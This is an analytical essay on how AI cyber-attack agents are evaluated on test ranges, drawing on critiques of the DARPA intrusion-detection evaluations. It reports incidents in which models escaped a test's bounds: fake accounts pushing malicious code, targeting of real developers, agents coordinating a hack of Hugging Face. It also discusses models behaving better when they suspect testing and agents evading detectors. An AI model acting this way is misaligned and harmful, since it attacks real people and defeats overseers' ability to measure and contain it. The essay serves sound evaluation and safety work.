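Adding a detector to a range makes the capability test partly a detection benchmark. The detector has to distinguish the agent's actions from everyone else's, so the old criticism of Eyrie's background traffic applies in full.

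McHugh noted, for example, that the DARPA background traffic apparently contained no harmless scans or probes. This encouraged participants to make their detectors very sensitive to scans, which would have produced far too many false alarms on a real network. Many operators could detect short scans reliably but ignored them because scans were so common and seldom led to anything worse. On a range where only the agent scans, the defender has no reason to ignore scans and could catch the agent at its first step by a method that few real security teams would use.

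Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe the undefended version of their ranges as an environment that changes only in response to the attacker. If adding a defender was the only difference, then any activity the defender had not caused must have come from the attacker. The defender could raise an alarm at every unfamiliar login and never be wrong. This is a reason to be careful with the zeros in the table, though it does not prove that their defenders relied on the absence of other activity.

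Blocking an attack is also easier on a network without users. Opus 4.6 took 4 to 15 minutes to finish its first round of tightening security on MHBench. A company could rarely work so fast, because a stricter setting may stop the payroll software as well as the intruder. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, cite Microsoft's advice to run each new policy for 30 days in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, and to add exceptions for the company's own software before enforcing it. On a range without users, the defender isn't penalized for any of this disruption. The range's builders could add simulated staff and report how much of their work still succeeds after the defender has finished.

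### Why most alarms are false

Background traffic matters so much because attacks are rare. McHugh illustrated this with an example based on a 1999 paper by Axelsson. Suppose a detector makes a million decisions, 20 of which concern real intrusions. It catches all 20 and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the target DARPA had set. It will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms are genuine.

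In general, let *b* be the base rate, which is the share of events that really are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the detector catches, and *f* its false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are genuine is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In McHugh's example, the base rate *b* is 0.00002, the detection rate *d* is 1 and the false alarm rate *f* is 0.001. The detector already catches every attack, so only a lower *f* can raise the share of alarms that are real. Cutting *f* to 0.0001 would leave about 100 false alarms, and 17% of all alarms would be real. When a detector catches every attack, false alarms outnumber real ones whenever the false alarm rate is higher than the base rate.

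Real security teams face worse odds than this. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of alert logs from security operations centres, the offices where analysts monitor an organisation's networks. Analysts there received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13, came from true attacks. If one analyst can read 100 alerts a day, reading them all would take 240 to 1,340 analysts.

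Some of Axelsson's critics thought the problem was exaggerated, because a detector can dismiss most packets by their protocol alone. If a filter removed 990,000 of the million events without error, a 0.1% false alarm rate on the remaining 10,000 would produce only about ten false alarms. McHugh partly accepted this objection, which is one more reason to state the unit of analysis.

### False alarms per day

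The number of false alarms per day, the measure McHugh disliked, grows with the number of harmless events a detector classifies. A detector that raised 10 false alarms a day on the 66,000 daily sessions of the 1998 DARPA test data would raise about 1,000 a day on a network with 6.6 million daily sessions, if the mix of traffic were the same. The higher count would not mean that the detector had become worse.

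A daily count of false alarms from a small range is almost useless for predicting the count at a large company, unless the evaluators also publish the number of events. Even then the estimate may be poor, because a company with unusual software may have a different false alarm rate.

The number of alerts an analyst can review does not grow with the traffic. McHugh used Lincoln Laboratory's limit of 100 alerts a day and assumed that up to five would be real detections. That leaves 95 false alarms, so on a million events a day the false alarm rate can be at most 0.0095%, less than a tenth of DARPA's target. With ten million events and the same number of attacks, the limit falls to 0.00095%.

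### The same agent on a quiet and a busy network

In a hypothetical case, an agent sets off five alerts during a one-day attack. The detector's false alarm rate is 0.1%, and one analyst reads at most 100 alerts a day, chosen at random. The analyst recognises a real alert on reading it, so reading any one of the five is enough to catch the agent.

On a range with 10,000 harmless events a day, there are about ten false alarms. The analyst reads all 15 alerts and catches the agent. With a million harmless events, there are about 1,005 alerts, and the analyst has to leave 905 of them unread. The chance that all five of the agent's alerts are among those is

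(905/1005) × (904/1004) × (903/1003) × (902/1002) × (901/1001) ≈ 0.59,

so the chance of catching the agent is about 41%. The same calculation for other amounts of traffic gives:

| Harmless events a day | False alarms | All alerts | Share the analyst can read | Chance of catching the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 105 | 95% | Almost 100% |
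| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 10% | 41% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,005 | 1% | 5% |

The agent, the detector and the analyst are the same in every row. Suppose the agent completes the attack in 60% of runs when nobody is watching, and that it always fails when caught. Its success rate would be zero on the quiet network and about 35% with a million harmless events. An evaluator who tested only the quiet network might report that ordinary monitoring defeats the agent.

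The example leaves out a lot:

- Analysts don't read alerts at random. Their software sorts alerts by severity and groups those that seem related, which should raise the chance of catching the agent. It would help less against an agent that set off only minor alerts.
- Analysts sometimes dismiss a real alert, particularly after hundreds of false ones.
- The agent does not adapt. A real intruder might deliberately set off false alarms to bury the others.
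- An alert is useful only if somebody reads it in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on "Zero Energy" took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an analyst who was six hours behind would have read about it after it was over. The same delay would have left more than nine hours to interrupt a run of median length.

The figure of five alerts is also invented, and a detector may well produce none. Prinos and Brush cite a study in which most of eleven commercial endpoint products neither blocked nor recorded most of the attacks in four test scenarios.

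### Errors in both directions

Leaving out the defender makes an attacker look more dangerous than it would be on a monitored network, but adding a defender to a silent network makes the defence look better than it is. Adding a defender therefore doesn't necessarily make a range more realistic, and the attacker's true success rate may not lie between the defended and undefended results. A badly designed defence could also make the attacker look too strong, for instance if the builders added so much artificial noise that no analyst could cope.

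Artefacts can also help the defender. If the agent's machine is the only one on the range with a certain kind of address or operating system, the detector can flag that machine regardless of what it does, much as time-to-live values exposed attacks in the DARPA data. Evaluators could check for this by having a simulated employee do ordinary work from the agent's machine. If the alarms continue, the detector has learned to recognise the machine.

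Alerts left over from earlier runs can have a similar effect. Prinos and Brush, who work for the security company Horizon3.ai, tested AI agents that choose security settings. They used their company's automated tool to attack eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial endpoint product. In early trials, alerts accumulated from one run to the next until Defender rated the machines as high-risk. It then isolated machines, restricted user accounts and shut down the attack tool almost at once, so several runs in a row produced hardly any data. An evaluator who did not know about the old alerts could have mistaken this for an excellent defence.

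Prinos and Brush now clear the alerts, release isolated machines and reset the risk ratings after every run, but they still have to lift one kind of account restriction by hand. Resetting the product does not make it fully predictable, because it automates some decisions by a method its maker does not disclose. Prinos and Brush found that its behaviour varied during the evaluation. Evaluators could reduce the effect of such changes by alternating defended and undefended runs.

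### Measuring the detector before the attack

The first step is to count the detector's alarms when no attack is under way. Evaluators could run the detector on the range without an agent, run it with the same settings on two or three real networks, and compare the number of alarms of each type per million events. McHugh had wanted such a comparison for Eyrie. The rates need not be equal, because evaluators can correct for a consistent difference, such as the detector raising half as many alarms per million events on the range as on real networks.

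Few companies will let an outsider record their traffic, but more might share a list of old false alarms with the names removed. Evaluators could add these to the analyst's queue alongside the alerts from the range, much as Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic with simulated attacks. But an analyst who investigates a borrowed alarm will find no matching activity on the range and can dismiss it in seconds, so the method would work best when analysts have to make their first decision from the alert alone.

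Knowing that an attack is coming also helps the defender, so some sessions should contain no attack, and the defender should not know which ones. No practical test could make attacks as rare as they are in real networks, but even a few sessions without an attack would show how often the defender isolates a machine or locks an account for no reason. They would also expose a defender that scores well by shutting everything down.

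### Fixing the defender's workload

The result also depends on who is defending and how much time they have, so evaluators should settle both before the first run. For a human team, they should state the number of analysts, their experience, how many alerts they can read in a day, how long they take to respond and what they may do without approval. An analyst who has to phone a manager before disconnecting a server will stop fewer attacks than one who can disconnect it immediately.

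For an AI defender, the equivalent details are the model, its instructions, its tools and its budget. Kassianik and colleagues tested models on defensive investigation and concluded that choosing the right searches mattered more than making many of them. Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4% of the points with 309 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash earned 73.9% with 4,938. The strongest models came close to their best results within about 20 calls per question.

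That test would not be enough to choose a defender for a range, however. Its questions are about two attacks that had already happened, a defaced website and a ransomware infection, so the agent doesn't have to work out whether there was an attack. A model could answer every question correctly and still miss a new attack among thousands of false alarms. The dataset is also public, and some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs.

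AI defenders also make results harder to compare over time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that defended ranges will stay difficult as models improve, because the defenders improve too. This should delay saturation, but it also means that attackers tested in different years face different defenders. If attackers succeed in 30% of runs both this year and next, both sides may have become much stronger, or neither may have changed. Evaluators could keep one old defender unchanged to compare attackers over time, and add a current one to test how well today's attackers do against today's defenders.

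### Success with and without defenders

Evaluators should report attack success with and without defenders, on the same network and with the same token budget. The undefended result shows whether the agent can carry out the attack, and the defended result shows how often it succeeds against one particular defence. If an agent fails only when a defender is present, the logs should record which alarm or control stopped it. Prinos and Brush recommend tracing each block to the policy responsible, because the defending agent may get credit for an attack that a commercial product stopped by itself.

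An agent that isn't penalized for noise has little reason to be quiet, so the alerts it sets off on an undefended range may greatly overstate how visible it would be when trying to hide. Evaluators should tell the agent that the network is monitored, as any sensible intruder would assume. They should tell it the same thing in the undefended runs to isolate the effect of the defender. Separate runs without this warning would show how much extra time and how many extra tokens the agent uses to stay hidden.

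An easier first step is to let a detector record alerts during undefended runs without acting on them. Evaluators could then use a calculation like the one above to estimate how many of the agent's alerts a real team would have read. This would not show how the agent reacts when somebody disconnects its machine or changes a stolen password. Irregular instead includes evasion as one of three subjects in its set of short tasks. Such tasks can show whether an agent knows how to avoid a detector, but not whether it can stay hidden throughout a long attack.

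The comparison also needs more than the usual ten runs. If an agent succeeded in six of ten undefended runs and two of ten defended ones, a gap at least that large would appear about 17% of the time even if the defender had no effect. With 12 successes in 20 and 4 in 20, the figure falls to about 2%. Suitable numbers to publish for each set of runs would be:

| What to report | Without a defender | With a defender |
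| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed attacks, out of all runs | Yes | Yes |
| Alerts caused by the agent | Yes, if a detector was recording | Yes |
| Runs in which the defender noticed the agent, and how long it took | – | Yes |
| Runs in which the defender stopped the attack | – | Yes |
| False alarms per day, with the number of harmless events | Yes, if a detector was recording | Yes |
| Harmless work that the defender interrupted | – | Yes |

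Detecting attacks and stopping them need separate rows because alias2-mini detected attacks very quickly but was poor at stopping them. The false alarm figures should include sessions without an attack, because every alarm in those sessions is false and nobody has to work out afterwards which ones the agent caused.

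## Deciding which conclusions survive the flaws, and publishing the evidence

Even a range with defenders, fresh tasks and careful marking will have flaws, and evaluators have to decide which of their conclusions those flaws undermine. McHugh raised this problem for the DARPA evaluations under the heading "Does It Matter?" He put the burden of proof on the experimenters at Lincoln Laboratory, who had to show that the simulated traffic had not distorted the results.

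### The missing pilot study

A pilot study is a small trial of a method before anyone relies on its results. McHugh wanted one to check whether artificial data could stand in for real data and whether generating it had introduced too many errors. He suggested that the laboratory could have run some commercial detectors on the recordings to find faults before the research groups received them. He blamed much of the omission on a lack of money, and thought many of the flaws might not have occurred if the laboratory had been given funds for validation and pilot studies.

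A pilot for a cyber range could be just as modest. Evaluators could take two or three agents that have already attacked a real network, as in the university study by Lin and colleagues, and check whether the range ranks them in the same order as their results on that network. The experiment behind AISI's July 2026 incident was a pilot of a sort, since AISI was comparing a new range with an existing one. But agreement between two ranges doesn't show that either resembles a real network, because both may have the same faults.

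### What the DARPA programme achieved

McHugh thought the evaluations were worth critiquing at length. He compared his article to a book-length attack on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by a writer who considered it the only encyclopaedia worth criticising.

Critics had little else to criticise, because the DARPA recordings were the only substantial data on which researchers could repeat a comparison of detectors. A group at the University of California, Davis had built software to generate background traffic and intrusions, but seems to have tested only one detector with it. IBM's research laboratory in Zurich described a test bed in 1998 but reported no results from it. More than 160 sites had downloaded the DARPA recordings by the time Haines, Rossey and Lippmann described Lincoln Laboratory's next steps in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*.

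Participants disagreed about the programme's value. According to McHugh, several researchers credited it, and especially the recordings, with much of their progress. Others complained that the evaluations took a third to a half of their total effort and brought them little benefit.

The 1999 round was better partly because the laboratory listened to critics. McHugh and others had suggested at a meeting that August that participants should explain their detectors' errors. Some of the explanations were specific enough for a designer to act on, which a detection rate is not. Lippmann and colleagues report that many systems missed an attack on a network's address tables because they did not monitor ARP, the protocol the attack used. Many also missed a command that crashes Solaris because they did not reconstruct the remote session in which the attacker typed it.

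The laboratory's paper on the 1999 results also answers two of McHugh's doubts. The program that recorded the traffic printed a daily status line, which never showed a lost packet. The traffic averaged about 411 megabytes a day, which Lippmann and colleagues admitted was low for a large company or university but called representative of Air Force data from 1998. They did not give the Air Force's rate, so readers could not check the comparison.

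They defended the false alarm figures more narrowly, arguing that the figures could be used to compare detectors on the same traffic, but that finding the rates at real sites would require measurements on restricted data. They planned such measurements, but the later paper by Haines and colleagues does not report any.

### LARIAT

The laboratory then built a test bed that other researchers could run themselves, the Lincoln Adaptable Real-time Information Assurance Testbed (LARIAT). A user chose how much traffic of each kind to generate over the day and scheduled the attacks. The software cleared leftovers from earlier runs, generated the traffic and launched the attacks. It then searched the attacker's logs and the victim machine for evidence that each attack had worked, and undid the changes. Haines and colleagues had learned that this was necessary in 1999, when attacks failed and machines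 crashed for reasons that were hard to predict.

LARIAT removed some limits of the recordings. Users could test detectors that query or reconfigure other machines, which is impossible with a recording. They could raise the traffic rate and measure the increase in false alarms, which McHugh had only been able to estimate. They could also launch attacks from addresses that the background traffic used, which should have made unfamiliar addresses less useful for identifying attacks.

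The simulated users, however, behaved much like those of 1999. Multiplying their traffic by ten would show how a detector handles ten times as much simulated traffic, but not real traffic. The same is true of an AI range. Its builders can add hosts and users at will, but they still have to show that the result resembles a real company.

### New attacks and false alarms

The best detectors of 1999 caught on average only 19% of the new attacks, and ten of the 58 attack types escaped every system. Lippmann and colleagues called the poor results on new and stealthy attacks "relatively independent of evaluation details". Those results depended on the traces each attack left and on what each detector examined. A detector that never reads ARP traffic will miss an attack through ARP, however realistic the rest of the traffic is.

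McHugh accepted the finding about new attacks. He credited an anonymous reviewer with pointing out that the background traffic had almost nothing to do with that finding, and added that the laboratory could therefore probably have reached it with much less work. Haines and colleagues similarly proposed listing where each attack leaves evidence and which data each detector reads, then looking for gaps between the two lists before running an experiment.

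The known artefacts strengthen the finding because most of them made attacks easier to detect, so without them the detectors would probably have caught even fewer new attacks. The exact figure of 19% is less secure, since it comes from 62 attacks that the laboratory chose. The failure to detect some stealthy attacks also depended indirectly on the background traffic. Detectors overlooked slow scans because their designers had set them to report only faster ones. Reporting slower scans would have caused more false alarms, and the size of the increase would have depended on the background traffic.

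The false alarm figures depended entirely on that traffic, and McHugh thought they deserved little weight until somebody had validated it. The traffic was light and regular, and Lippmann and colleagues add that participants had three weeks of training data to tune their systems on. Both conditions would make false alarms rarer than on a busy real network.

### Judging which way a flaw pushes the score

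None of these researchers set out a general procedure, but their reasoning suggests one:

1. State the conclusion as narrowly as its intended use allows.
2. Set aside the flaws that cannot affect it. Haines and colleagues note, for example, that unrealistic control messages between machines do not matter to a detector that never reads them.
3. For each remaining flaw, write down whether it raises the score, lowers it or could do either, and estimate by how much.
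4. Call the conclusion safe if the remaining flaws are too small to change it or push the score the other way. Call it weakened if they could explain part of the result, and unsupported if they could explain all of it or if the test never measured the thing in question.

Applied to the DARPA evaluations, the procedure gives these verdicts:

| Conclusion | Main flaws | Effect on the result | Verdict |
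| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 1999 detectors missed most new attacks | Artefacts that exposed attacks | Raised detection rates | Safe |
| One detector was better than another | Artefacts and an arbitrary mix of attacks | Could favour either | Weakened |
| Detectors would raise fewer than 10 false alarms a day at a real site | Light, regular traffic without crud | Lowered false alarms | Unsupported |
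| Research systems were better than commercial ones | No commercial product took part | Unknown | Unsupported |

The last row refers to a comparison in the laboratory's paper on the 1998 test. To represent commercial detectors, the laboratory used a simple program that searched for fixed strings. McHugh looked up the two systems the laboratory cited as typical and found both considerably more sophisticated than this program.

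Two flaws with opposite effects cancel out only if those effects are about the same size. Adding real traffic to the DARPA recordings was so useful because it let Mahoney and Chan measure how much the artefacts had contributed.

Sometimes nobody knows which way a flaw biases the results. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack more freely than it would in reality, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models much less aggressive than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests. Anthropic suggested that better training might have contributed, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised the test. That possibility weakens the conclusion that they would also behave better outside tests.

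Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because the models often gave invalid reasons for thinking they were in one, and a model could reach the same conclusion for equally bad reasons on a real network.

### The claim that a model can take over a small network

AISI describes its ranges as tests of attacks on "small, undefended enterprise networks" that the attacker can already access. Claude Mythos Preview completed the range "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, and a newer checkpoint of the model completed it in six of ten. The claim to test is that the model can take over such a network.

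| Flaw | Effect on the success rate | Effect on the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defenders, and a foothold provided at the start | Raises it | None, because the claim states both conditions |
| Few dead ends | Raises it | Weakens the step from the range to a real company |
| One planned route and no careless employees | Lowers it | None, since a real network may be easier |
| A limit on tokens | Lowers it | None |
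| Undetected cheating or faulty marking | Raises it | Could overturn the claim until somebody checks the successful runs |
| Only one network of this kind | Unknown | Rules out a general success rate |

The claim that the model can take over this particular range is safe once a person has read the transcripts of the successful runs and found no cheating. Repeated successes also make random marking errors a less likely explanation. If the marking wrongly passed 5% of failed runs at random, a model that always fails would have only about a 1% chance of three or more recorded successes in ten. But even ten successes would not rule out a shortcut that works every time, because the resulting errors would not be random.

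The shortage of dead ends slightly weakens the claim that the model can take over some real companies of this kind. That claim is still very plausible, because a real company is likely to have weaknesses that no designer planned. The claim that the model would succeed at 30% or 60% of such companies is unsupported, because both percentages come from a single network.

### The claim that a model cannot attack a defended network

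"The Last Ones" can neither support nor refute a claim about defended networks, because it has no defenders. Suppose instead that a model fails all ten runs on a range with an AI defender, and the evaluators want to conclude that the model cannot attack a defended company.

| Flaw | Effect on the success rate | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No harmless activity to hide among | Lowers it | Add simulated staff and sessions without an attack |
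| A defender free to disrupt the company's work | Lowers it | Count the work it interrupts |
| Too few tokens, or weak tools | Lowers it | Rerun the failures with more of both |
| Refusals | Lowers it | Switch off the safeguards, or report refusals separately |
| A broken step on the only route | Lowers it | Complete the route by hand |
| A defender less skilled than a real security team | Raises it | Test against a stronger one |

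Five of the six flaws make failure more likely, so together they could explain the whole result, and the claim is unsupported. The sixth, the weak defender, makes failure less likely, but there is no reason to think it outweighs the other five. The evaluators can safely conclude only that the model did not beat this defender in ten attempts under these conditions.

If the same model succeeded on the same network without a defender, refusals, broken steps and poor tools would be much less likely to explain its failure against one. The token limit might still explain it, because hiding from a defender may take extra tokens.

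Evaluators also need far more runs to show that success is rare than to show that it is possible. After ten failures in a row, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the success rate is still 31%. Lowering it to 5% takes 72 failures in a row. At AISI's July price of about $85 for a long run with Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker's tokens for 72 runs would cost roughly $6,000. Tests with human defenders would also require staff for 72 sessions.

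A flaw that lowers the success rate therefore casts doubt on claims that a model cannot do something, while one that raises the rate casts doubt on claims that it can. Evaluators who publish both kinds of claim need to list both kinds of flaw, preferably before they see the results, when it is harder to judge a flaw by whether it suits them.

### McHugh's demand for a public record

Readers can check such verdicts only if they can see the evidence. McHugh relied on published sources as far as possible and thought relying on private ones would be bad scholarship. Experiments on this scale are likely to influence a field long after the people who ran them have moved on. He wanted the public record to be complete enough for others to repeat the work and understand why the evaluators made their decisions.

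The record of the 1998 test fell short of this in 2000. The fullest descriptions were a student's thesis and a conference paper, and some of the other material was on a password-protected website. McHugh suspected that grouping the attacks differently might have changed the ranking of the systems, but he could not check because the public reports did not give results for individual systems.

The laboratory did, however, publish its recordings. McHugh calculated Eyrie's data rates from the training files, and Mahoney and Chan needed the traffic to find the artefacts. If the laboratory had published only its scores, most of the flaws might never have been found. Outsiders cannot examine a private cyber range in this way, so a lack of published criticism is not evidence that the range is sound.

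### Publishing checks without publishing solutions

Evaluators have better reasons for secrecy now than Lincoln Laboratory had. Solutions published today may be in the training data of next year's models. A complete range with its scoring program could also help somebody train an attack agent. The DARPA recordings posed less of a risk, since most of the attacks came from scripts and programs already in circulation. McHugh even wanted a service that would supply researchers with the latest attacks on demand.

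Much of the evidence about a range's quality would give away little about its solution, though. A reasonable division might be:

| Evidence | Risk in publishing it | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers of hosts, configurations and dead ends, with figures for real networks | Low | Publish |
| Scores of trivial baselines, and disagreements between graders | Low | Publish |
| Known flaws and the direction of each | Moderate, if an agent could exploit one | Publish the direction at once and the details after a repair |
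| Full transcripts | High, because they contain solutions | Show to independent reviewers |
| The range itself and its planned route | High while it is in use | Publish when it retires |

The last row would let outsiders examine an old range as thoroughly as Mahoney and Chan examined Eyrie. The outsiders' findings would come too late to change the original test, but they could still correct its conclusions and improve the next range. To prove that nobody had altered the range in the meantime, evaluators could publish a cryptographic hash of its files before the first run. A hash is a short string computed from the files. It would almost certainly change if anyone edited them, and it reveals nothing useful about their contents.

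### Independent review

Outside reviewers can examine evidence that evaluators cannot safely publish. McHugh described reviews in which experts examine the project itself, even while it is still running. He contrasted these with the review of a paper before publication, in which reviewers seldom ask deep questions about the project. He knew of few project reviews in computer science, but one in the 1980s uncovered substantial problems and had a lasting influence on its area.

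METR has recently carried out reviews under quite different conditions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed. Publishing these terms was good practice, but if companies vetoed only unfavourable reviews, the public record would be too favourable even if every published review were honest.

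Anthropic's agreement with METR on four incidents in its own cyber evaluations gives METR much wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. An outside investigation can also be quick. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed a security incident. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days.

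The review of AISI's incident has been slower. On 4 August, AISI announced that it intended to work with METR on an independent review, but the two had not yet settled its scope. XenoSpectrum still listed the review as upcoming in late October, and METR does not appear to have published it by early December.

AISI has disclosed a good deal itself. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* praised the 35-page technical report that AISI released within a week of discovering the problem. AISI also searched its old evaluations for similar behaviour. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it had by then scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing nearly four million messages. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, it published an account of its security changes and announced that most evaluations could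 resume.

Anthropic and AISI then published separate analyses of Mythos 5's behaviour on the same day. Both had a stake in the results, since Anthropic built the model and AISI ran the test. But their interests differ, so it is reassuring that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. Publishing separately also let readers see that they disagreed about why newer models did better, which a joint report might have obscured.

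A review of the incident would mainly cover how the agents behaved and how AISI contained them. McHugh asked whether a test measures what its evaluators claim, and answering that would need a different review, by people with access to the range, its scoring program and the complete list of runs. They could repeat the trivial baselines, grade a sample of transcripts and check the direction assigned to each known flaw. They could then publish the results without revealing any step of the route.
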